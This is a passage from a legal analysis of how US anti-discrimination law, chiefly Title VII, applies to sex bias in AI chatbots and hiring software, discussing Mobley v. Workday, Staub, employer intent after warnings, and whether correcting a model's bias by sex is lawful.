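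The Sixth Circuit had taken the opposite view in *McNeal v. City of Blue Ash* (2024), asking whether the environment left the employee "worse off." A federal trial court in Ohio has since read that decision as changing the standard, according to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2026). The same blog reported in December 2025 that the Second Circuit had called *Muldrow*'s effect on these claims "still unclear." The Tenth Circuit's position seems more consistent with the Supreme Court's older harassment cases, which *Muldrow* did not overrule.

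Where the older standard applies, a woman would have the strongest case if she had to use a tool every day and its output repeatedly belittled her as a woman. She would also need a reason to hold the employer liable, such as its failure to act on her complaints. The EEOC offers little help in predicting the outcome because it rescinded all of its 2024 harassment guidance in 2026.

### Stories and training exercises

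Text about women in general is even further from an employment action, even when its stereotypes are easy to measure. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected about 148,000 short children's stories from five models. They generated nearly 29,000 of these by asking for a simple story without specifying character traits. They counted names and other words that indicate a character's sex. In GPT-4o's stories, about 72 percent of those words were male. Three other models produced similar results, while the smallest used slightly more female words than male.

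When the researchers asked for a trait that psychologists associate with women, such as empathy, the share of female words in the stories generally rose. Traits associated with men, such as assertiveness, had the opposite effect. A girl who reads many of these stories may come to think that assertiveness is for men, but Title VII gives no claim to her or to an adult who reads them at home.

An employer might use similar stories in training, with men making the decisions and women getting upset. The nearest recent case, *Young v. Colorado Department of Corrections* (2026), concerned race. A white employee complained about a training session whose materials generalized about white people and included a definition of "white fragility." The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his hostile environment claim. He had attended one session and resigned four months later, and he had not shown that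 the materials affected his duties, his dealings with colleagues or his career.

The Tenth Circuit contrasted Young's case with *Chislett v. New York City Department of Education* (2025), in which the appeals court in New York held that diversity trainings may have created a hostile environment for a white employee. In an earlier appeal by Young, the Tenth Circuit had also suggested that a continuing programme of mandatory training with similar content might support a claim. An employer would therefore probably not be liable for a single exercise that stereotypes women as emotional, but the risk would be greater if employees had to attend one every month.

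Such portrayals may cause harm even when no term of employment changes. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this harm using image searches rather than text. They showed people search results containing mistakes, some of which reinforced a stereotype, such as a picture of a woman in the results for "oven". Participants found the stereotypical mistakes more upsetting than neutral ones, and women reported more harm than men. But the researchers found little immediate change in participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

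A court can award damages for distress once a plaintiff has proved intentional discrimination, but distress at a portrayal does not prove the discrimination. In Young's case, the Tenth Circuit relied on an earlier ruling that comments causing offence are not enough to change the conditions of a job.

### Can stereotyping be discrimination when nobody acts on it?

The philosopher Erin Beeghly argues in *Stereotyping as Discrimination* (2021) that stereotyping a person can itself be a way of treating that person differently. She defines stereotyping as judging someone by real or apparent membership in a group. She imagines an employer who interviews a young woman, expects her to have a baby within ten years, keeps quiet about it and hires her. Beeghly uses the case to question the common view that he stereotyped the woman but did not discriminate against her.

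Beeghly argues that stereotyping saves effort. In an example she takes from Frantz Fanon, a Black man on a train asks in fluent French for the dining car, and a white passenger answers in pidgin. If the passenger would have listened properly to a white man, he has already treated the Black man differently by not bothering to listen. Beeghly also argues that thinking involves the body. When people hear an Asian woman's voice as too loud because they expect her to be quiet, the way they look at her and respond is part of their judgment. On either argument, stereotyping is discriminatory treatment in some cases but not all.

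In her most ambitious argument, Beeghly compares stereotypes to the Briggs Initiative, a 1978 California ballot measure that would have barred gay people from working in public schools. Voters rejected it, so no school ever applied it. Beeghly maintains that it still treated gay people in a discriminatory way, because it set out a rule for them that did not apply to others. She thinks a stereotype does the same, since classing someone as a woman brings in standards for how a woman should behave. If she is right, stereotyping is always discriminatory treatment, even if no one acts on the standard and the woman never hears of it.

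The argument about rules applies to a model's text better than the others do, because the others depend on having a body or on listening less carefully to save trouble, and a model does neither. The Briggs Initiative set out a rule even though it never took effect, and a chatbot that advises women to be modest about their achievements also sets out a standard, in this case for one sex. It is less clear that a story sets such a standard merely by having a boy as its hero.

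Beeghly's claim is about ethics, and she does not think that all discrimination in her sense is wrong. She would drop the usual requirement that discrimination leave somebody worse off. Title VII is narrower, because under *Muldrow* to discriminate against a person means to treat that person worse. Kavanaugh came closest to her view when he wrote that the discrimination is harm, but he still required a change in the job. The woman the employer hired despite his private expectation has no claim under any of the opinions in *Muldrow*.

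There are good reasons for the narrower rule. Beeghly's definition is so broad that it covers her own guess that a stranger on the bus works at a hospital. Courts could not police such thoughts, and the senators who passed Title VII promised that courts would not have to. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, raises a related problem with Beeghly's later book, which holds that stereotyping can be wrong in many ways, with no single test. If two people disagree about whether a stereotype is wrongful, Puddifoot argues, the theory does not give them a way to settle it. That may be acceptable in philosophy, but it is a problem for judges, who have to decide such disputes.

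### Chatbot users who are not employees

Most people who use a chatbot have no Title VII claim because they don't work for the company that runs it and haven't applied for a job there. A woman who asks ChatGPT at home what salary to request may get worse advice than a man would, but the advice comes from OpenAI, which doesn't employ her.

A recruitment agency's chatbot is different. Title VII forbids employment agencies to discriminate because of sex in referring people for jobs, and that provision doesn't contain the phrase about terms and conditions on which *Muldrow* turned. If the agency's chatbot steers women away from engineering, a plaintiff might not need to identify a term of any particular job. (Whether a software vendor counts as an agency is a separate dispute.)

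Outside employment, the Fair Housing Act is the law that most directly regulates words. It forbids anyone to "make, print, or publish" a statement about the sale or rental of a home that indicates a preference based on sex. Courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand the statement, so the plaintiff need not prove what the landlord intended. A landlord who posts a model's description of a flat as "ideal for a professional man" has probably violated the Act, even if he would happily have rented to a woman. The federal retreat from disparate impact doesn't weaken this rule, because the rule concerns what a statement indicates rather than its statistical effects.

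Regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbid lenders from making statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected trait. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Chicago held that the Act protects people who have not yet applied. A bank's chatbot that tells a woman to come back with her husband could violate that rule. In November 2025, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed narrowing the rule to statements that signal an intention to discriminate, which would make it harder to apply to a chatbot's unintended remarks.

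Title IX covers schools and universities that receive federal money. Its regulations forbid counselling materials that treat students differently by sex, but they expressly exempt textbooks and curricular materials. A school's career chatbot would probably violate the regulations if it behaved like Hossain and colleagues' biased model, which, when working alone, recommended occupations dominated by women in 93.5 percent of its essays about women. A reading exercise full of heroic boys would not violate them. A federal court struck down the Education Department's 2024 revision of the Title IX rules in January 2025, but the provisions on counselling and textbooks date from the 1970s.

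Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies Title IX's ban on sex discrimination to health care providers that receive federal money. A 2024 rule extends the ban to software that supports decisions about patients, including AI. Since May 2025 the rule has required providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use traits such as sex, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. If a model summarizes a woman's chest pain as anxiety when it would have flagged a man's for urgent tests, and her doctor relies on the summary, she has received worse care. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left those on software in place.

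Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on public accommodations, forbids hotels, restaurants and theatres to discriminate by race, color, religion or national origin. It doesn't cover sex discrimination, so it would not help an ordinary customer of a chatbot company even if a court treated a chatbot as a public accommodation.

Most states forbid businesses to discriminate against customers by sex. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers "all business establishments" and provides at least $4,000 in damages for each violation. The state's supreme court applied it in 1985 to a car wash that gave women a discount. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a woman pursue a claim that Facebook had withheld insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. A customer who received worse salary advice because she was a woman could similarly argue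 that she received a worse service. But Unruh claims of this kind require intentional discrimination, so she would face the same dispute about intent as a Title VII plaintiff.

### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment is a weak defense for a company sued over text that proposes or carries out an unlawful transaction. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed a city to bar a newspaper from listing job advertisements under separate headings for men and women. The same reasoning covers the landlord's listing. It also means the First Amendment would not protect an employer's discriminatory bonus just because a written review preceded it.

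The First Amendment argument is much stronger for a story. People are free to publish stories with sexist characters, and a law that punished a company for the stories' message would probably be unconstitutional. Harassment law falls in between, because a hostile environment can consist entirely of words and the Supreme Court has never fully explained how far the First Amendment limits such claims. Courts also haven't resolved whether a model's output is anyone's speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

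Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, offers a different defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that it protected Craigslist from liability for discriminatory housing advertisements its users wrote. The same year, another appeals court refused Roommates.com that protection for requiring users to state their sex and their preferences about housemates, because the site had helped to create the unlawful content.

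A chatbot resembles Roommates.com more than Craigslist, since it composes the sentences itself. Its developer could respond that the words come from the user's prompt and other people's writing. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that Section 230 might not protect text an AI generates, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on this, and apparently neither has any federal appeals court. The issue matters most to companies whose chatbots serve the public. Section 230 would help Elena's employer little in a suit over her bonus, because her claim concerns what the employer paid her, not what it published.

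## Who the discriminating actor is

Title VII binds only labor unions, employment agencies and employers with at least fifteen employees. Its definition of "employer" includes an employer's agents. A language model is none of these. It cannot be an agent under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that American courts often follow. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A plaintiff therefore has to find a person or company responsible for the model's output.

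Suppose Paul, a recruiter at a freight company, has 40 applications for a dispatcher's job. He pastes the résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, asks for the best five candidates and interviews only those. The chatbot ranks Nina ninth, with a note that her way of dealing with late drivers sounds abrasive. Under a man's name, the same résumé would almost always reach the top five, with a note that he sounds decisive. Nina might try to hold the freight company responsible, or Paul, or the laboratory that developed the model. If the company had bought a screening product instead, she might also sue the vendor.

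### The company and its recruiter

The freight company is the easiest to connect to the decision. Screening applicants is Paul's job, so when he turns Nina down, the company has turned her down. It can't avoid responsibility by saying that the chatbot chose. In a footnote to *Manhart*, the pension case, Justice Stevens wrote that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities "by delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells." That reasoning applies even more strongly to a chatbot, which, unlike a corporation, is not a legal person.

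Connecticut has now put a similar idea into a statute. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state's SB 5 has barred employers since October 1, 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. It may change less than that suggests, because blaming the software was never a good answer to a discrimination claim. The company's better argument is that nobody there meant to treat Nina worse for being a woman. Strictly speaking, that isn't a defence, because a disparate treatment plaintiff has to prove intent as part of her own case, and a ban on a defence doesn't obviously relieve her of proving it.

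Nina can't recover damages from Paul himself under Title VII. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that individual supervisors are not liable. Congress had exempted small employers to protect them from the cost of lawsuits, and the court found it inconceivable that Congress meant to make individual employees liable. The court also expected a company that had to pay damages to quickly correct the employee responsible.

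Paul's state of mind still matters a great deal, because a company can only intend something through the people who work for it. In this example, Paul wanted a shortlist by lunchtime. He didn't read Nina's résumé and had no opinion about women as dispatchers. Nina can show that the company rejected her and, with enough reruns of the chatbot, that her sex probably changed the result. What she lacks is a person who acted because of her sex. (She would struggle to prove disparate impact from a single batch of 40 résumés.)

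### The biased subordinate

Her lawyer might compare the chatbot to a prejudiced colleague whose advice Paul followed in good faith. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented the time he spent on military duty. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, reviewed his file and fired him. Staub had no evidence that Buck herself was hostile to reservists.

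The Court held that the hospital could still be liable, and that Buck's own review of the file did not automatically protect it. An employer is liable if a supervisor, out of bias, does something intended to cause a dismissal or similar harm, and that act is a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. Lawyers call this "cat's paw" liability, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. Staub sued under a statute protecting members of the military, but the Court noted that its wording was very similar to Title VII's, and lower courts apply the rule to both.

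The causation part of *Staub* fits the chatbot very well, since Paul relied on the ranking even more heavily than Buck relied on the supervisors. But the chatbot was not hostile to Nina and did not intend her to lose the job, and the Court blamed the hospital because one of its agents had acted on a prejudice. If a court dropped the parts about bias and intent, employers would be liable for any stereotyped input that affected a decision. Bornstein's side wants roughly that, but *Staub* doesn't go that far.

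A plaintiff could look for the missing intention in the people whose writing or ratings trained the model, but most of them never worked for the freight company. Even if the company had trained a model on its own supervisors' ratings, those supervisors would have meant to hold back the women they were rating. They could hardly have meant to reject an applicant they had never heard of.

*Staub* becomes useful once a person exploits the model's bias. Suppose Paul has noticed that the chatbot prefers men and is pleased, because he thinks dispatching is a man's job. He sends its five names to a manager who knows nothing about the chatbot and who picks one of them. Paul is now in the position of Staub's supervisors, and the manager's innocence does not save the company. (The Court left open whether the rule covers coworkers as well as supervisors, but a recruiter who decides which applicants a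 manager sees has some of the employer's own authority.)

### How Workday became a possible defendant

If the freight company had licensed a screening product, Nina could also consider suing the vendor. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* sued the vendor and none of the employers that rejected them.

The 2024 and 2025 rulings concerned race, age and disability because the plaintiffs had not yet added their sex discrimination claims. But the rulings' reasoning about who counts as an employer applies to every trait Title VII protects, including sex. Duane Morris reports that the court later found good cause for adding the sex discrimination claims late.

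The main ruling on vendors is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, which Judge Lin issued on July 12, 2024. Mobley gave three reasons why Workday fell under the federal statutes. Lin rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted that Workday could be an agent of the employers that used its software. That was enough to let the case continue, so she didn't decide whether Workday was also an "indirect employer," a company that interferes with someone's chance of working for another employer.

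On agency, Lin relied on decisions from other appeals courts holding that a company becomes an employer's agent when it takes over a function that employers traditionally perform. In one, *Spirt* (1982), an outside administrator ran a pension plan whose mortality tables produced higher payments for men. Lin observed that on Workday's theory, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. She saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes handing a task to software from handing it to a person.

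Workday relied on *Miller*, the decision protecting supervisors. Lin answered that Workday was not an individual with limited resources. At the hearing, she had also asked about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employers would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for that discrimination unless the vendor counted as an agent.

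That hypothetical vendor knew what its tool did and meant it to happen. Mobley had not alleged this about Workday, so his claims of intentional discrimination failed, while his disparate impact claims survived. On disparate impact, Lin compared Mobley's experience to a case in which more than a hundred similar applicants all fail to get jobs with one employer. Together with his allegations about biased training data, this made it plausible that the software was rejecting people for reasons other than their qualifications.

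On intent, Lin accepted that the software could have inferred that Mobley was Black and over forty from his 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Mobley argued that Workday also knew about the discriminatory effects, but she replied that under Ninth Circuit precedent, awareness of a policy's effects is not enough.

An agency theory would let Nina sue a vendor under Title VII, but to win a disparate treatment claim she would still have to prove that the vendor intended to discriminate, just as she would against the freight company.

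### From 2025 to the motion to decertify

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. Unlike in an ordinary class action, people must opt in to a collective action. This one was open to anyone aged 40 or over who had applied for a job through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations."

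Workday objected that nobody fitted the description because Workday didn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and grades the match as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant graded "low" might well count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software could not reject anyone by itself. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason not to notify applicants of the case. She was applying a lenient standard and left Workday free to challenge the collective again once both sides had gathered evidence.

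The 2026 rulings mostly concern side issues in the case. On March 6, Lin held that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants as well as employees, and dismissed some of the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, according to HR Dive. Bussing sums up that order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiffs rewrote the dismissed claims, and Lin let them proceed on June 22. She also rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law depended on its customers' liability. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. But she threw out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to choose its own staff, since the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that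 she had refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

On September 14, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action as well. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their allegation that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the AI may reproduce any biases that shaped those workforces. Workday disputes this. The proposed classes cover sex as well as race, age and disability.

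Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features or to nearly 500 that had not.

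That last point could seriously weaken the applicants' case if it proves correct, because it suggests that they would have done no better without the software. But applicants' accounts of being rejected or ignored are a crude measure. An employer might reject 95 percent of applicants with or without the feature but choose a very different 5 percent. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Does an employer control software it can't inspect?

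No appeals court has reviewed Lin's ruling on agency. She ruled with the support of the EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), filed on Mobley's side, but the EEOC has since withdrawn its guidance on hiring software. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that none of this weakens the ruling, because the ruling never depended on the EEOC. Title VII doesn't define "agent," but the Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) that when Congress uses a term with a settled meaning in the common (judge-made) law, courts should presume Congress intended that meaning. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must find a statute's best meaning for themselves, which leads them back to the common law.

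Chang takes that meaning from the Restatement. An agency relationship exists when one party (the principal) agrees that another will act on its behalf and subject to its control, and the other agrees or simply does what was asked. An employer that signs a contract with Workday and uploads its job postings has agreed, and Workday screens applicants for the employer's benefit. Control is harder to show, because the employer can't see how the software weighs a résumé, let alone direct it.

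A vendor can therefore argue that it is an independent contractor and not an agent. A caterer, for example, isn't the agent of a company that tells it when to serve lunch but doesn't run its kitchen. Chang correctly replies that agency depends on the facts of the relationship, even if the contract calls the vendor an independent contractor. But this doesn't answer a vendor whose argument is based on those facts.

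Chang's better reply is that the employer keeps the *right* to control the software even if it never exercises that right. The employer can cancel the contract, switch off features, change settings, audit the results and overrule them. The Restatement also allows for agents whose professional judgment the principal may not direct. A lawyer, for example, is the client's agent even though the client doesn't tell the lawyer what to think about a point of law. Chang calls the arrangement "Functional Control Inversion," meaning that the employer has handed over the moment-to-moment screening while keeping the right to intervene.

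The powers to cancel the contract and to ignore what was bought are weak evidence of agency, because any customer has them, including a caterer's. The power to change the settings is stronger evidence, because it resembles giving instructions while the work is going on. But it can also hurt the plaintiff's case, because the more closely an employer dictates what the software does, the more the software resembles a tool for applying the employer's own criteria. Lin held that a vendor is not liable when an employer uses its software merely for that purpose, as when someone sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and filters out those over forty.

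The plaintiff therefore needs to show that the employer had enough control over the vendor to be its principal, and that the vendor had enough discretion to be more than a toolmaker. Candidate Skills Match may meet both conditions, since the employer writes the job posting and the software evaluates how well each applicant matches it. Chang also cites a Tenth Circuit decision that requires only minimal control for agency, much less than for employment. The independent contractor objection probably fails for a product like this one, though not as easily as Chang suggests.

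Chang's argument is also in some tension with the ruling it defends. Lin did not cite the Restatement. She asked what function the employer had delegated, and she treated the *absence* of tight control by Workday's customers as a reason to hold Workday liable, because nobody else was in a position to control its software. An appeals court that applied the common law, as Chang does, would have to ask about control directly, and Workday might prefer that question to Lin's. Its public statements don't help it much, however. A spokesperson told HR Dive that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes." Workday means that its customers have not delegated their decisions, but the plaintiffs could quote that statement to show that Workday works under its customers' control.

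### Scoring and storing

Chang distinguishes between vendors by how much of the decision the employer has handed over to them. A vendor that stores résumés in a searchable database makes no decisions about applicants, so it is not an agent, but a vendor whose software rejects applicants before any human opens their files is an agent. Many products fall in between. For example, software from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, produces recommendations for a recruiter to review. For these products, Chang would ask whether recruiters really consider the recommendations or almost always follow them. A plaintiff might point to advertising that promises to cut screening time, or to figures showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

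This is sensible, but it means a vendor could sell the same product to two customers and be an agent of only one, depending on how much work each customer's recruiters do. Workday similarly argues that a court could judge agency only job by job. Lin's 2025 order partly avoided this problem by locating the harm earlier in the hiring process. She wrote that applicants whom the software marked down had to compete "on unequal footing," however much weight each employer gave the result.

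Chang also cites *Staub* to argue that a biased recommendation can still cause harm when a recruiter has the final say. The case supports that point about causation, but Staub's supervisors were prejudiced, so it can't establish that a vendor with no discriminatory purpose discriminated intentionally.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, job applicants avoid these questions by suing another maker of hiring software under laws on consumer reports, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Chang suggests that their lawyers, who include a former chair of the EEOC, chose those laws because Eightfold only recommends candidates to recruiters and would be harder to portray as an agent.

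### The laboratory that trained the model

Paul used a chatbot directly, with no vendor between him and the laboratory that developed the model. The chatbot did more than a database does, because it ranked Nina. If ranking applicants were enough to create an agency relationship, the laboratory would be in the same position as Workday.

Chang thinks it would not be, and compares the situation to *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, received false statements about a man named Walters, and recognized them as false within about an hour and a half. The court ruled for OpenAI. In Chang's reading, the journalist wrote the prompt and judged the answer, and so remained the decision-maker.

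The comparison doesn't fit Paul well, because he wrote the prompt but didn't judge the answer. If the test is how much weight the output carried, the chatbot's ranking carried all of it. By Chang's own reasoning about recruiters who approve everything, the laboratory would then be the freight company's agent. *Walters* was also about defamation, and the court had no reason to consider agency.

A better reason for excluding the laboratory is that it never agreed to screen applicants. The freight company didn't ask it to, and may not know that Paul uses the laboratory's chatbot. The laboratory answers questions from anyone on almost any subject, which is hard to describe as agreeing to act for a particular employer. Chang gives a similar reason for excluding developers of open-weight models, who have no relationship with the employer and may never learn that it exists.

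The answer could change if the laboratory were more directly involved in hiring. If it sold the freight company a recruiting assistant that ranks applicants, it would be a vendor like Workday, and Lin's reasoning would apply. In an intermediate case, the laboratory rents its model to a vendor that builds the screening product. Agency law recognizes subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. The laboratory might be a subagent if it helped design the product, but probably not if it only charged the vendor for each request.

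The theory Lin left undecided, interference by an indirect employer, is little more help to Nina. The leading case is *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973), in which a male private nurse alleged that a hospital had kept him from female patients who wanted to hire a nurse. The hospital wasn't going to employ him, but it controlled his access to the people who would. The laboratory had no such control over Nina's access to the freight company, because Paul had her résumé and could have read it.

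Even if Nina overcame all these obstacles, she would still have to prove the laboratory's intent. Its staff have probably read published studies showing that models sometimes score men and women differently. But knowing this in general is very different from intending that a freight company reject a woman for sounding abrasive.

### After a warning

Unlike Mobley, Nina can test the system that ranked her, because anyone can use the chatbot. Suppose she writes 39 fictitious résumés to stand in for the other applicants and has the chatbot rank them with her own résumé, a hundred times under her own name and a hundred times under men's names. Her résumé makes the top five 15 times under her own name and 80 times under men's names. She sends the results to the freight company, which thanks her and lets Paul carry on as before. A month later he rejects another applicant, Olga, in the same way.

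The company will argue that it still has no discriminatory intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs, although more than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. The legislators knew that the law would shut women out of many good jobs. But it would have been unconstitutional only if they had passed it at least partly "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it. Lin applied a similar rule when she dismissed Mobley's intent claims. The freight company keeps the chatbot to save time and regrets its effect on women.

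Olga can answer that Nina's test showed different treatment, not just an unequal effect. The Massachusetts law treated men and women who had not served alike, whereas the chatbot treated the same résumé differently when only the name changed. By adopting the chatbot's rankings anyway, the company comes close to the position of Johnson Controls, the battery maker. Johnson Controls wrote its own policy, but it is hard to see why an employer that knowingly adopts someone else's should be in a better legal position.

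Other areas of law support the same conclusion. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats a result as intended if a person is substantially certain that it will follow, even if they don't want it. The Supreme Court mentioned that definition in *Staub*. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), a Title IX case, the Court held that a school can be liable for one student's harassment of another if it knows about the harassment and responds with deliberate indifference. The harasser is not the school's agent, so the school is liable for its own failure to act.

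Employers can cite *Bivens v. Zep* (2025), in which the Sixth Circuit held that negligence did not make a company liable under Title VII for a customer's harassment of a saleswoman. The company had to intend the harassment. That rule would protect an employer that negligently failed to test its chatbot. But the court defined intent to include being substantially certain that harassment would result, and an employer that has read Nina's results and changed nothing may qualify.

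Continued use after a warning like Nina's should therefore be enough to send Olga's disparate treatment claim to a jury, although apparently no court has yet ruled on such a case involving a model. A vaguer warning, such as one that Paul's shortlists contained few women, would support her claim much less. A newspaper article about biased chatbots would support it even less, because results vary so much between models and prompts. The warning must also reach someone whose knowledge counts as the company's. Agency law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn about matters within their jobs, so a letter to Paul would probably be enough.

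Plaintiffs will find it harder to prove what a company learned from its own tests. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge in *Mobley* refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that Workday's attorneys had curated the data, so attorney-client privilege protected it. A vendor or employer that tests its software through its lawyers may therefore be able to keep a bad result from the people it affects, although it can't claim the same privilege over a letter from an applicant.

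Nina's letter helps Olga much more than it helps Nina. The company received it after rejecting Nina, so the letter can't show what anyone there knew or intended at the time.

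## Whether correcting a model by sex is itself discrimination

An employer that learns its model marks women down will want to repair it, and nearly every repair requires somebody to consider applicants' sex. Title VII protects men in the same words as women. If the repair costs Andrew an interview, he can claim that he lost it because of his sex. (A repair may also take something from women, since many recent models favour them.)

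Suppose the freight company tests a new screening model before using it. The model scores applicants out of 100, and the company plans to interview everyone who reaches 75. The testers write files for equally qualified men and women. They find that the model takes 4 points off for a woman's name and another 8 for a degree from a women's college, although that college's graduates do the job as well as anyone. A quarter of the women went there. The company could hide applicants' sex from the model, choose a different model that predicts performance equally well, or add points to women's scores. (The figures are invented.)

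| | Man | Woman, mixed college | Woman, women's college | Women's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as found | 76 | 72 | 64 | 70 |
| Names and pronouns hidden | 76 | 76 | 68 | 74 |
| Different model, equally accurate | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Six points added for women | 76 | 78 | 70 | 76 |

Hiding names removes the deduction for the name but leaves the one for the college. It also makes the remaining bias harder to find, as Pauline Kim (2022) points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, because nobody can compare men's and women's scores without knowing each person's sex. The company could also try to delete every proxy, but many, such as work history, are useful for judging whether a person can do the job.

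Choosing a different model works because a prediction problem rarely has one right answer. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. Kim, one of the coauthors, writes in her own article that a change as small as leaving one person out of the training data can alter the result for somebody else. So some models will rely on the women's college and others won't. A company that rents a language model can't retrain it, but can run the same files through several models, or through one model with several sets of instructions.

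Adding six points makes the averages equal without removing either deduction. The graduate of the women's college still misses the interview. A woman from a mixed college now scores two points more than a man with the same record, so she gets an interview with 76 when he is rejected with 74.

Equal averages can also mislead a company choosing between models, because they can hide equal penalties for assertive women and accommodating men. Testers therefore need to compare matched files as well as pass rates.

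Some developers use a hybrid method called a disparate learning process. The developer uses data on sex during training to penalize the model for producing a gap between men and women, but the model does not have access to sex when it scores applicants. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, reports the criticism that such a model may narrow the gap by using proxies, and so treat people of the same sex differently for irrelevant reasons. It might reward playing netball because more women than men play it. A woman whose file looks like a typical man's would get no benefit and might score lower, even though the correction is meant to remove stereotypes and she is the applicant most like Ann Hopkins.

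### The New Haven firefighters

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows why the timing of a correction matters. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. All ten candidates then eligible to become lieutenants were white, and of the nine eligible to become captains, seven were white and two were Hispanic. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued.

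The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. The city had discarded the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white," even if its aim was benevolent. It could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. A lopsided result alone did not meet this demanding standard, because the city also had to consider its own possible defences.

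The Court was much more permissive about decisions made earlier. It wrote that an employer may consider, "before administering a test or practice, how to design that test or practice" so that everyone has a fair chance. The firm that wrote New Haven's exams had deliberately interviewed extra minority firefighters when it studied the job, and had put two minority assessors on each three-person oral panel. Kim reads the opinion as approving both steps.

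The freight company is still designing its process when it finds the deduction for the women's college. If it had scored 400 real applicants, disliked the proportion of women and rescored everyone, its position would be closer to New Haven's. Kim thinks *Ricci* would rarely apply even then, because job applicants haven't spent months studying for an announced exam, as the firefighters had. The Court stressed the firefighters' expectations, but its statement about why the city rejected the results doesn't depend on how hard anyone studied, so an employer would be rash to rely on the distinction.

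### Extra points for women

In 1991, Congress barred employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests," or using different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race or sex, even as part of an otherwise valid affirmative action plan. The Labor Department had been making such adjustments when it referred people to employers, converting each person's aptitude test score into a percentile within their racial group. Bent gives an example in which a raw score of 300 put a white candidate in the 45th percentile and a Black candidate in the 83rd.

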